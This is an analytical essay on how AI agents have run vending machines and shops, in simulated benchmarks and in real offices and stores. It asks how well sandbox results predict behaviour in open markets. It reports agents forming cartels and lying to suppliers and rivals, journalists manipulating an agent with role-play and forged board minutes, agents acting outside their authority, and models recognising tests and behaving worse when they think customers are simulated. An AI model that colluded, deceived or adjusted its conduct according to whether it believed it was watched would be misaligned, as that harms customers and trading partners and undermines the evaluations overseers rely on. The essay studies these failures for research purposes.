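*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine. The agent had to find products, order them from wholesalers by email, set prices and pay a $2 daily fee. A second agent played the person who fills the machine and collects the cash, and a language model wrote the wholesalers' replies.

A formula replaced the customers. It starts from a product's normal daily sales and adjusts them for price, weather, season and the variety on offer. In its simplest form, the price adjustment is

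$$q = q_0\left(1 + \varepsilon\,\frac{p - p_0}{p_0}\right),$$

where $q_0$ is normal sales at the reference price $p_0$, and $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly buyers react to the price $p$. If a soda sells ten cans a day at $2 and $\varepsilon$ is −1.5, raising the price to $2.40 cuts sales to seven cans. A formula like this never asks for a discount.

The best model in that first test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for one person who spent five hours on the same task. But every model failed in some runs. Agents forgot orders or tried to stock goods that had not arrived. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close the business, found that it was still being charged the $2 fee, and tried to contact the FBI.

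The current version, described in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, keeps the $500 and the daily fee but lasts a full simulated year. The score is the agent's bank balance at the end, averaged over several runs. Suppliers may now overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives these scores as of 24 September:

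| Model | Growth of the starting $500 | Average balance after one year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 31-fold | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 29-fold | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22-fold | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | 21-fold | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18-fold | $9,235 |

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, four times the best score here.

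*AutoVend* (2026), a later benchmark with several vending sites, points out that a final balance reveals little about why an agent did well or badly. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, came only 12th. According to a Chinese news article, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), the agent suspected that it was in a test and recalled from the Vending-Bench paper that every product had a reference price. It assumed that a supplier's collapse was a set-up, haggled weakly, and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. It is unclear whether the suspicion caused this caution, but a low score from such a run is poor evidence of how the model would manage a shop it believed to be real.

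### Rival machines at one location

Andon Labs also runs a multi-agent version called Vending-Bench Arena, in which each agent runs its own machine at the same location. The agents can email one another, trade and cooperate, but Andon scores them individually. In its published instructions for Vending-Bench 2, Andon tells the agent to maximise its profits and bank balance, and says it "will be judged solely" on that balance.

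In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel after being told to maximise profits. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the price of bottled water rose to $3 and the agent congratulated itself on its price coordination. It also sent rivals to expensive suppliers, later denied doing so, and sold chocolate bars at a large markup to competitors that were desperate for stock. It was hard to tell whether high prices amounted to collusion among the pricing agents discussed earlier, because most of them could not communicate. It is easier to tell in the Arena, where agents propose the agreements in writing.

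Agents do not always keep their agreements. In a later test, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

Models from the same company can also behave very differently. According to Andon Labs, Claude Opus 5 played six Arena games and either suggested a cartel or entered one every time. Opus 5.5 thought about colluding on roughly thirty occasions but always decided against it. Over four games in which Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 competed without colluding, Opus 5.5 earned 12% less than it had alone, GPT-6 Sol 27% less and Grok 4.7 25% less.

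All three still deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda when it told another wholesaler that its current supplier charged $1.00, and the wholesaler matched the invented price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not been charged for. Andon counts a false price as a lie only if the agent could see the true price or its reasoning shows that it made the number up, which rules out memory errors.

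GPT-6 Astra leads the table and Andon says it never lied, so a high score did not require dishonesty. Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 in the solo test, but refusing to join cartels does not explain the difference, because that test has no rivals to collude with.

*AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that the agents in one Arena test knew they were in a simulation. This might make the results less worrying, since people can cheat in video games without cheating in shops. One of Andon's founders replies that it is less clear whether models reliably separate simulations from reality.

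### A fridge in Anthropic's office

In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes Claude's instructions to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy, which meant a balance below $0.

The agent chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack. The customers and their money were real, but the supply side was partly simulated. According to Anthropic, the agent's emails went only to Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the fridge and posed as the wholesaler without telling the agent.

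The shop lost money. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted one too. The agent quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, then sold them at a loss. It also turned down an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15. For a while, it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

Customers also talked the agent into discounts and free goods. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up about 99% of its customers. At 25% off, an item that costs the shop $10 and is priced at $12 sells for $9. When an employee pointed out the problem, the agent announced it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

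On 31 March and 1 April 2025, the agent described a conversation with an Andon employee who did not exist, then claimed it would deliver products in person wearing a blue blazer. When people objected, it tried to alert Anthropic's security staff. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode.

Similar problems appeared in other offices and with other models. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven machines run by agents on six models, in the offices of AI and related companies. The machines took in more than $14,000, but no agent made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from Andon's staff.

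In the worst case, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 held a "happy hour" and sold $50 of store credit for $1. A customer asked for 1,000 of these credits, which came to $50,000 of credit for $1,000. The agent agreed and let the customer pay out of the new credit, so the shop owed almost $49,000 and had received no money. Someone eventually questioned the finances, and the agent consulted Andon and cancelled the orders. A spending limit would not have prevented this, because the agent was issuing credit rather than spending money.

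The second phase of Project Vend used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, with better tools and machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared as the phase went on. People still stocked the shelves, and the agent could not pay for anything except through a person.

Staff also had to stop the agent from making bad decisions. It was about to agree to a contract fixing the price of onions for January when an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, it tried to hire an employee as a guard at $10 an hour, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the wage was below California's minimum.

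### Seventy journalists and a forged document

In November 2025, Anthropic put a similar shop in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. The agent started with $1,000, Futurism reports. At first a person approved its orders, but later it could place orders of up to $80 without approval, according to Briefly's *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*. Joanna Stern, a Journal columnist, received the deliveries, stocked the shelves and recorded the inventory. Customers paid on the honour system.

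Stern's account, republished by To Vima, describes two versions of the agent. The first ran on Sonnet 3.7 and refused improper requests while only a few people could write to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the Slack channel. One of them used more than 140 messages to persuade the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it declared a day of free goods. Another cited a made-up company rule and told it to stop charging, and it set every price to zero. It also agreed to buy a live fish, and a PlayStation 5 that it gave away. By then it had lost more than $1,000.

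A PlayStation costs several times the $80 limit, so a person probably had to approve that purchase. The limit also did not protect goods already on the shelf, because the agent could set their prices to zero.

The second version ran on Sonnet 4.5 and was supervised by another agent, called the CEO. For a while it did not give goods away. Then a journalist forged a document stating that the business existed to bring fun to Journal staff, along with minutes of a board meeting that had suspended the CEO's powers. The shopkeeper passed these to the CEO, which accepted them after some discussion, and everything became free again. Andon ended the experiment after three weeks.

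Anthropic and Andon suggested that the agent may have lost track of its goals because its context window, the text a model can take into account at once, had filled up. That is possible, but Backlund and Petersson had found no clear link in their simulation between failures and when the window filled. Pressure from the journalists could explain the collapse on its own.

### A store with a three-year lease

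Andon Market, a shop run by an agent called Luna, opened in San Francisco in April 2026. Luna had a budget of $100,000, a credit card and the goal of making a profit, according to NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees*. It chose the products and prices, hired painters and a builder, and interviewed applicants by phone before taking on two employees. Unlike the agent in Anthropic's office, Luna could deal directly with outside businesses and sell to anyone who walked in.

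People still did the physical work and signed the legal documents. Andon's founders signed the lease, and attendants greeted customers and stocked the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Andon Labs legally employs the staff, handles personnel matters and coordinates their pay if the agent cancels a shift, according to a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's report. In Andon Market's post *On Running a Real Business*, the agent writes that it makes dozens of decisions a day and asks "the Board" for help when a tool breaks or it is unsure about strategy.

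The store lost about $13,000 in its first few weeks. The agent calculated that it needed to take in around $500 a day to break even. Half of that would cover the rent, which is $7,500 a month, or about $250 a day. By comparison, a simulated vending machine pays $2 a day. The agent also predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) summarised a local reporter's visit to the store, which had no customers and was still losing money fast.

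Some of the mistakes involved quantities and schedules. The agent ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then offered them for sale. It also forgot to schedule employees, and the store closed for three days. At Andon's café in Stockholm, another agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*).

Other problems affected the people who worked for the agent. It did not always tell applicants that it was an AI. In August it dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after it was reminded of the lateness policy it had written (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). The dismissal may have been reasonable, but an employer that forgets its own rules is likely to apply them unevenly.

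Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the store beyond marketing Andon Labs. Even if the store is a marketing exercise, its losses and mistakes are real. But the publicity could attract visitors who only want to see an AI at work, so the store's sales may be a poor guide to how an ordinary shop would do.

### What the simulation had shown, and what it had missed

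The stages compare as follows.

| Shop | Customers | What people did | Financial result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | A formula, plus refund demands | Nothing during the run | $9,235–$15,515 for the five models above |
| Anthropic's office, first phase | Employees | Restocked and posed as wholesaler | Loss |
| Anthropic's offices, second phase | Employees in three cities | Restocked, handled payments, stopped bad deals | Few loss-making weeks later on |
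| Newsroom kiosk | Nearly 70 journalists | Restocked and recorded inventory | More than $1,000 lost |
| Andon Market | The public | Served customers, handled legal and personnel matters | About $13,000 lost in the first weeks |

The first simulation had already exposed poor record-keeping. An agent that tries to stock drinks before they arrive and one that forgets to staff a store have both lost track of when things are supposed to happen. The simulation had also shown agents spiralling into emergencies of their own making. In the offices, the CEO and the shopkeeper sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence", and Andon saw a CEO agent describe a half-hour wait for human help with refunds as a nuclear crisis.

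Haggling, flattery and forged documents appeared only when people could talk to the agent. The first Vending-Bench could not have revealed agents' weakness to these tactics, because it simulated customers with a formula. The agents wrote to suppliers, but the suppliers did not try to cheat them. Designers can add a known trick to a simulation, but usually only after it has worked on someone. Andon added dishonest suppliers and refund demands to the second version after seeing what happened to its real machines.

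Finding customers is another problem that the simulation left out. In Vending-Bench, a machine with sensible stock and prices makes sales automatically, but a boutique can have both and still have no customers. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which agents start real online businesses, shows the same difficulty. Fifteen of the businesses it lists had together made 12 sales and lost $2,742, though they may have been very new.

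In the 2026 simulations, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 refused refunds that customers asked for, whereas the agents in the 2025 office shops gave away far too much. Newer models may be tougher, or agents may treat simulated customers worse than real ones. Running Opus 5.5 in an office shop would help show which explanation is right.

### Which repairs worked

Anthropic thinks one of its most effective changes was making the agent follow a procedure. Before answering a request for a new product, the agent had to look up the price and delivery time. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. The inventory system also began to show what each item had cost, and payment links let the agent collect money before placing an order. Each of these changes addressed a specific mistake from the first phase, such as selling tungsten cubes at a loss.

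The evidence for the new tools is that the shop's profits improved over time. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the model also improved during the same months and Anthropic rewrote the instructions. Anthropic also says that its employees had begun to tire of pressing the agent for deals. It did not run a matching shop without the new tools, so nobody knows how much each change contributed.

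The CEO agent was less successful. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the full price of a sale. The CEO turned down more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers, about one in nine, and approved the rest. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money in spite of the CEO.

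The CEO and the shopkeeper ran on the same model and shared many of the same blind spots. This can happen in any market where automated checks are built on one model. Another agent, which designed and ordered custom clothing and gifts, did better. Many of its products made a decent profit, and the shopkeeper could concentrate on food and drinks. Anthropic credits the clear division of work, though demand for company merchandise must have helped.

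Andon's monitoring agents read short stretches of conversation to save money, so they often cannot tell whether a statement is true. Human reviewers caught some things that software might have missed, including an unsent email offering to license algorithms from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which they blocked. Andon also found that reminding an agent of its profit goal helped it resist bad deals, but supports this with examples rather than measurements.

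Judging by the forged board minutes, a rule built into the checkout system is likely to hold up better than an instruction to the agent. A persuasive customer can talk the agent out of an instruction to stay profitable. A checkout system that rejects any price below cost would still do so after the agent had accepted the forgery, as long as the agent could not change the rule. Nobody has published a test of this in these shops, and the rule would need exceptions for spoiled food and genuine sales.

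### Why permeability alone cannot explain the results

The shops lost more money as they opened to the outside world, but their models, tools and customers also changed. The first office shop ran on Sonnet 3.7, while the best simulated results come from models released more than a year later. The tools changed between the two phases of Project Vend, and Andon's founders planned to replace the store's model as newer ones came out. The simulated customers were a formula, while the real ones were first friendly colleagues, then journalists looking for a story, then passers-by.

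The second phase offers the closest thing to a fair comparison. Sonnet 4.5 with a CEO agent ran shops in Anthropic's offices and in the newsroom, both with real goods and real customers. Loss-making weeks became rare in the offices, while in the newsroom the agent gave everything away. The two shops were similarly permeable, so the customers probably account for much of the difference in results. The comparison is still imperfect, because the journalists had already practised on the weaker version and the newsroom trial was much shorter.

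None of the physical shops has a human shopkeeper for comparison, either. One of Andon's agents offered to sell a Cybertruck for $1, which a person running the same fridge would not have done. But a person opening a boutique with a rent of $7,500 a month might well have lost $13,000 in the first few weeks.

Andon could isolate the effect of permeability by giving the same model the same tools and instructions in a simulation and in several similar offices, then opening one channel at a time. One group of shops might take orders only through a checkout, while another might also let customers write to the agent. Both groups would sell real snacks for real money, so a difference in profits would show how much the conversations cost.

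## How far sandbox results predict open markets

Even a well-controlled comparison of office shops would describe only those shops and the people who used them. External validity is how far an experiment's results hold outside it. Some features of a sandbox make agents look safer than they would be in an open market and others make them look worse, so a builder can't correct for them all with one safety margin.

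### Low stakes, friendly traders and few attackers

A market in cheap goods can be free of attacks even if its agents are easy to fool, because an attack may earn too little to be worth developing. In Project Deal, half the deals were for $12 or less, and the average price was about $20. Suppose an attack costs $5,000 to develop, works once in 100 attempts and gains the full price of an item. At $20 an item, each attempt earns 20 cents on average, so the attacker needs 25,000 attempts to break even. At $2,000 an item, 250 attempts are enough.

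Higher stakes also change what honest companies do. Anthropic expects that businesses may learn to optimise for AI agents' attention, as online shops did for people's, and that this may not benefit customers.

Most people in these experiments were friendly to the experimenters. In the Latent Space podcast episode *Reality*, the founders of Andon Labs say they pitched their first real vending machine to Anthropic because they thought people would vandalise it in a public place. According to Andon Labs, the seven office machines that followed had more than 500 users and took in about $28 from each. Customers at the newsroom kiosk set out to break the shop, and the results give some idea of the weaknesses that friendly users had not exposed. Surveys can add further selection bias. Only 52 of Project Deal's 69 participants finished theirs, and anyone who found the experiment tedious may have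 been more likely to give up.

The simulations by Bansal and colleagues included attackers, but tested only five kinds of manipulation, all written in advance. If each new trick independently has a 0.5% chance of working on a given model, the chance that at least one works is about 2.5% with five tricks and over 99% with 1,000. In an open market, an attacker who finds a trick that works can use it again, and others can copy it.

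### One model, a short run and a small population

All the traders in each market run by Struski and colleagues used the same model, and all the agents in Project Deal were Claude models. If a model tends to hold out for a better price, all the agents in such a market hold out at once. An open market would have a mixture of models, and there is no simple rule for predicting what the mixture would do. Varied sellers lowered prices in Keppo and colleagues' experiments, but not reliably in Lee's. In the simulated Nepalese town, Regmi and colleagues found that changing the model shifted every outcome they measured, so a result from one model may not hold for another.

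Two weeks was too short to judge the town's inequality, as it was for its wealth rankings. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). In the single 26-week run, it rose slightly during the first two weeks, then fell until about week ten and levelled off.

Running a market for longer does not guarantee that its agents will learn. The town's agents kept inviting one another to talk even though 97% of the invitations failed, usually because of a limit on simultaneous conversations, which the error message stated. A developer who saw these failures would have rewritten the agents' instructions. In an open market, much of the learning may come from developers and businesses changing their agents, and a sandbox with fixed instructions leaves that out however long it runs.

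Size matters partly because the number of possible pairings grows faster than the number of participants. The smaller Magentic Marketplace has 3,267 possible customer-restaurant pairings. The larger one has about three times as many participants and 30,000 pairings. A platform with a million customers and 10,000 businesses would have ten billion. Bansal and colleagues warn that some harmful interactions become apparent only at scale, even when each part of a market works well alone.

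Scale also determines how often a rare failure turns up. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a failure that happens once in ten million conversations. A test of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of including it, but it would occur about ten times a day in a service that handled 100 million conversations daily.

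### Results with a short shelf life

On 28 May 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Opus 4.8 formed fewer cartels than earlier models and showed none of their deception. Twelve days later, *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Anthropic's next model was willing to lie and collude. Inferring from the first post that newer models behave better would therefore have been a mistake. Later results were also mixed, since Opus 5 colluded and Opus 5.5 refused to.

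Some of this variation may come from the test rather than the models. Andon gives every model the same simple tools and instructions, but its founders acknowledge in an interview with Latent Space that these may suit one model better than another for reasons people can't see.

Findings about a market's rules should stay valid longer than measurements of a model's behaviour. If agents accept the first offer they receive, businesses will compete on speed, whichever model the agents run on. But researchers have to remeasure how often agents do this for each new model.

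### When one person's gain is another's loss

In many experiments, some participants get a better agent and the rest serve as the comparison group. In a market, the two groups trade with each other, so giving one group better agents also changes the other group's results, an effect statisticians call interference. Medical trials can usually compare groups this way because one patient's pill usually has no effect on another patient.

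Suppose every trade creates $10 of gains for the two sides to share. Two equal agents split the gains evenly, but a better agent can take an extra $2 from an ordinary one.

| Agents in the trade | Person with the better agent | Person with the ordinary agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary agents | – | $5 each | $10 |
| One better, one ordinary | $7 | $3 | $10 |
| Two better agents | $5 each | – | $10 |

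Imagine 100 trades, each between a better agent and an ordinary one. Compared with a market of ordinary agents, the people with better agents gain $200 and the others lose $200, so the total stays at $1,000. A researcher who compares the two groups will find a gap of $4 a trade, but a better agent gains its principal only $2, because the gap also includes the other side's $2 loss. If everyone switched to better agents, nobody would gain anything over the market of ordinary agents.

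The number that matters for a whole market is what Chawla and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Double Diagonal Estimator*, call the global treatment effect:

$$\text{GTE} = Q_{\text{everyone treated}} - Q_{\text{no one treated}}.$$

$Q$ is the rate of bookings on a platform, but it could equally be total welfare. In the example, $Q$ is $1,000 in both cases, so the effect is zero. Project Deal had two markets in which everyone used Opus but none in which everyone used Haiku. Without the second term, it can't show directly how much of Opus's advantage was new value and how much came from the Haiku users.

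Interference has caused large errors in experiments on human marketplaces. *Experimental Design in Two-Sided Platforms* (2020) cites an auction experiment by Blake and Coey in which interference made the estimate wrong by a factor of two, and simulations by Fradkin in which a change to search results looked 50% more effective than it was. An experiment on Airbnb raised guest fees for only some listings. According to *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020), interference accounted for at least 32.6% of the estimated effect, presumably because many guests who avoided the more expensive listings booked the others instead.

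Randomising buyers instead of sellers doesn't solve the problem. As *Interference, Bias, and Variance in Two-Sided Marketplace Experimentation* (2021) explains, both groups of buyers draw on the same supply, so each purchase by a treated buyer leaves less for the untreated ones.

Some platforms therefore randomise both customers and listings, and apply the change only when a treated customer looks at a treated listing, which gives four kinds of pairing to compare. Chawla and Syrgkanis prove that, for small effects in a simplified market, the standard estimate from these pairings is too high and their own is too low. A platform could calculate both to get a range that should contain the true effect. Real markets may not meet the proof's assumptions, although the same pattern appeared in the paper's more realistic simulations.

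Another solution, which *Limiting Bias from Test-Control Interference in Online Marketplace Experiments* (2020) attributes to Fradkin, is to randomise across separate markets. Airbnb can't easily do this for a single city such as Paris, because it has only one Paris market. But a sandbox builder can run one copy of a market in which everyone has the better agent and another in which nobody does.

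### Why thousands of trades can be weak evidence

Comparing whole markets avoids interference, but it leaves far fewer observations. Project Deal's 782 deals came from four market runs, and the deals within a run are not independent. An early sale changes who still has money and what is left to buy. If there are $R$ runs with $n$ trades each, the variance of the average price is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{trade}}^2}{Rn},$$

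where $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ measures how much the underlying average differs between runs and $\sigma_{\text{trade}}$ how much prices differ within a run. Extra trades in the same runs reduce only the second term. With invented values of $2 for the first and $20 for the second, the typical error in the average price is as follows.

| Market runs | Trades in each | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 195 | $1.23 |
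| 4 | 10,000 | $1.00 |
| 40 | 195 | $0.39 |

Fifty times as many trades barely helps, while ten times as many runs removes about two-thirds of the error.

Comparing two kinds of market is harder still. Suppose both of Project Deal's all-Opus markets had produced more welfare than both mixed ones. Six different pairs of markets could have ranked highest, so if the model made no difference, this result would come up by chance one time in six, however many trades each market had. With four markets of each kind, all four all-Opus markets would produce more welfare than all four mixed ones by chance only once in 70.

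The simulated town produced 2.44 million agent decisions, but its comparison of two models depends on nine pairs of runs, each pair with matching starting conditions. For every outcome, all nine pairs differed in the same direction. The probability of that happening by chance is

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^9 \approx 0.004,$$

which is the lowest p-value that nine pairs can give with the test Regmi and colleagues used. They had planned 30 runs of each kind, with 15 as a fallback, but ended up with nine that were twice as long. Longer runs guard against stopping too early, and more runs guard against chance, and both cost money.

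Cartel formation also gives only one yes-or-no result per market. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* reports that Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. A gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally likely to form cartels.

Human benchmarks can have the same weakness. Struski and colleagues averaged ten runs for each AI model but compared them with human prices from a single session run by Smith. Decades of similar experiments support the finding that people converge on the predicted price, but the size of the gap between people and models is less certain.

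### Do agents know they are being tested?

People who take part in an experiment know it, and AI models often seem to know too. *'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models that shopped in Magentic Marketplace, could tell when it was being evaluated. Haiku 4.5, the weaker model in Project Deal, recognised one set of Anthropic's safety tests so often that the company did not publish the full results. Anthropic said it did not trust them to represent the model's behaviour in real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025).

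In 2025, Needham and colleagues found that leading models could distinguish tests from real use better than chance, although *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that the best of them did worse than a simple human baseline. By 2026, some tests were very easy to spot. When Williams and colleagues asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from tests, the copies said yes for at least 98.9% of transcripts from every kind of standard test and 5.38% of real conversations. Obvious features, such as exam-style questions, often made the tests recognisable. A market of invented restaurants may well contain similar clues, though Williams and colleagues did not test one.

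A model that can recognise a test when asked doesn't necessarily consider whether it is being tested while it works. In tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, depending on the test. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal activity of all six models it examined differed between test prompts and real ones. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess one leading model because it had mentioned being tested so often.

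The best evidence that awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour comes from an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, summarised in *The Evaluation Differential* (2026). The model acted covertly more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about being tested, and less often when they added such reasoning.

In that case awareness made the model look safer than it was. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that the opposite can also happen, because a model may misbehave if it thinks its actions have no consequences. Andon saw signs of this in Vending-Bench, where Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment since "customers are part of the simulation anyway". AI Engineer (2026) describes the model considering whether to withhold a refund for a defective item on the grounds that a simulated customer could not be harmed.

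Other tests show that the effect of suspecting a test is hard to predict. In *SayDo* (2026), models controlled simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it seemed to suspect a test and 39% of the others, but this may be because it suspected tests more often when the safe choice was obvious. In one episode, it suspected that the right answer was to refuse an unsafe instruction to pour something, then decided that the test probably required pouring it, and did so. Models' stated views can also change. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), most models wondered in more than half of the samples whether internet services such as GitHub were simulated, but all except GPT-6 Astra said more often that they were real.

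A sandbox with visibly artificial goods can make an agent look better or worse than it would in an open market, probably depending on what the agent thinks is at stake. An agent that overcharges imaginary customers might treat real ones better. An agent that ignores a crude planted instruction because it looks like a safety test might fall for a subtler one in a real shop. These errors affect different results, so a builder can't assume they cancel out.

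Making the market more realistic should make agents less likely to suspect a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment from suspicion caused by the task itself. For an ordinary task such as buying lunch, convincing menus and prices may be enough to avoid suspicion. An agent in charge of a country's currency reserves might suspect a test even if the data were convincing, because people rarely give models such jobs.

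Williams and colleagues show how realistic a simulated environment can become. They had one AI model imitate the responses that another would get from software tools, then asked a third to pick out the real session from pairs of real and imitated ones. The third model chose the imitation 11.6% of the time at first. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after the imitator received records of earlier sessions, a copy of the relevant code and read-only access to online services. A market builder could similarly let agents see real shops' catalogues without letting them buy anything, which would make the market more permeable to information but not to money or goods.

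### An older argument about laboratories

Economists debated whether experimental results hold in the real world long before AI agents could trade. Levitt and List (2007) warned in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?* that people may be more generous in a laboratory than outside it. Participants know that a researcher is watching, the sums are usually small, and the task may look like a test of character. Volunteers may also differ from people who trade for a living.

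Camerer replied in *The Promise and Success of Lab-Field Generalizability in Experimental Economics*, first circulated in 2011, that most experiments aim to establish general principles and don't need to resemble one particular outside setting. Where researchers had deliberately matched the laboratory to the outside setting, he found no replicated evidence that the results failed to carry over. This defence is limited because only a handful of studies had made such a close match.

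Being watched is an even greater concern with AI agents, because they can react to the test itself as well as to an observer. The concern about low stakes changes, because a language model doesn't keep the profit. Its principal does, though, and higher stakes also attract attackers and lead companies to give their agents harsher instructions. Volunteers are still unrepresentative, but they are now the principals, and the experimenter chooses the agents.

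Camerer's point about close matching also holds up well. The first Vending-Bench matched the real shops in record-keeping but not in conversation with customers, and it predicted only the record-keeping failures.

AI agents remove one difficulty in comparing behaviour in experiments and markets. Students in a laboratory and dealers in a market are different people, and a dealer who takes part in an experiment remembers it afterwards. With AI agents, a researcher can put identical copies of a model, with the same instructions and no memory of each other's experience, in a sandbox and in an open market. If the copies behave differently, the cause must be the setting or chance.

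Repeated runs can rule out chance as the cause of a result. The runs start out the same but soon diverge, because models usually choose their words partly at random. Struski and colleagues needed repeated runs partly because they left this randomness at its default setting. The people who use the agents can't be copied, so a re-run with stored preferences, as in Project Swap, leaves out how they would have reacted to the new results.

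### Testing the predictions

The most direct test is to write down a forecast before opening the sandbox and compare it with what happens. Williams and colleagues did this for a chatbot by replaying past ChatGPT conversations with a newer model. They forecast how often the model would misbehave in each of 20 ways, and fixed the forecasts before looking at records of real use. Across three models, including two they checked retrospectively, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

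Some kinds of misbehaviour are always more common than others, which makes the forecasts look better than they are. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well overall. The forecasts were more useful where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating that assumption in 8 of 11 cases. The worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21, mainly because the test environment didn't match the real one.

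A market forecast needs a similarly simple baseline, such as a prediction of no change. Suppose agents in a sealed market pay for the first offer 70% of the time, and the builder predicts that this will rise to between 80% and 90% once outside businesses can make offers. If the true figure is 72%, the builder's prediction was less accurate than assuming the rate would stay at 70%. Markets will also be harder to forecast than chatbots, because one person's conversation rarely affects another's, whereas a business that learns to answer faster takes orders from its competitors.

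A second test is to run the same market at two levels of permeability. The builder could create six pairs of markets with matching agents and goods, then let outside sellers into one market in each pair. If chance alone decided the direction of change, the result would move the same way in all six pairs about 3% of the time. The builder should also check whether the ranking of rules or models stays the same. If one rule gives customers the lowest prices in both versions, a sandbox can help builders choose between rules even if it gets the prices wrong.

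The last test is to compare sandbox results with live agent commerce. Outside researchers may have only old or incomplete data for this, but such data can still be useful. When Williams and colleagues replaced OpenAI's private records with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, their typical error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Market data, however, would also have to include the offers that agents rejected or didn't wait to receive, which records of completed purchases omit.

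## Moving from a sandbox to open deployment

AI agents don't have to pass a sandbox trial before they are allowed to shop. By late 2026, several companies let agents buy from ordinary online stores, so anyone who opens a sandbox gradually does so while other agents are already buying on the open market.

### How open agent commerce is in late 2026

An agent can click through a shop's website as a person would, or it can use a protocol, a shared format for messages between programs. Forrester names two front-runners for shopping, Google's Universal Commerce Protocol and OpenAI's Agentic Commerce Protocol. A shop that gets an order from an agent also needs to know whether the customer approved that item at that price. Google's Agent Payments Protocol sends evidence of the approval with the payment, according to AAIF, an industry body for agent standards. Mastercard has a similar product, Verifiable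 Intent, though the company's chief executive calls the present arrangements a patchwork, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* (2026).

OpenAI's first checkout, inside ChatGPT, attracted few customers, and the company discontinued it. In November 2026, OpenAI launched a wallet that lets agents pay at retailers' own checkouts, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026). Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200. Link, a wallet from the payment company Stripe, works with agents such as Meta's Muse. In October, Link still required users to approve every purchase, according to Exame's *Compras feitas por agentes de IA crescem 38 vezes em um mês* (2026).

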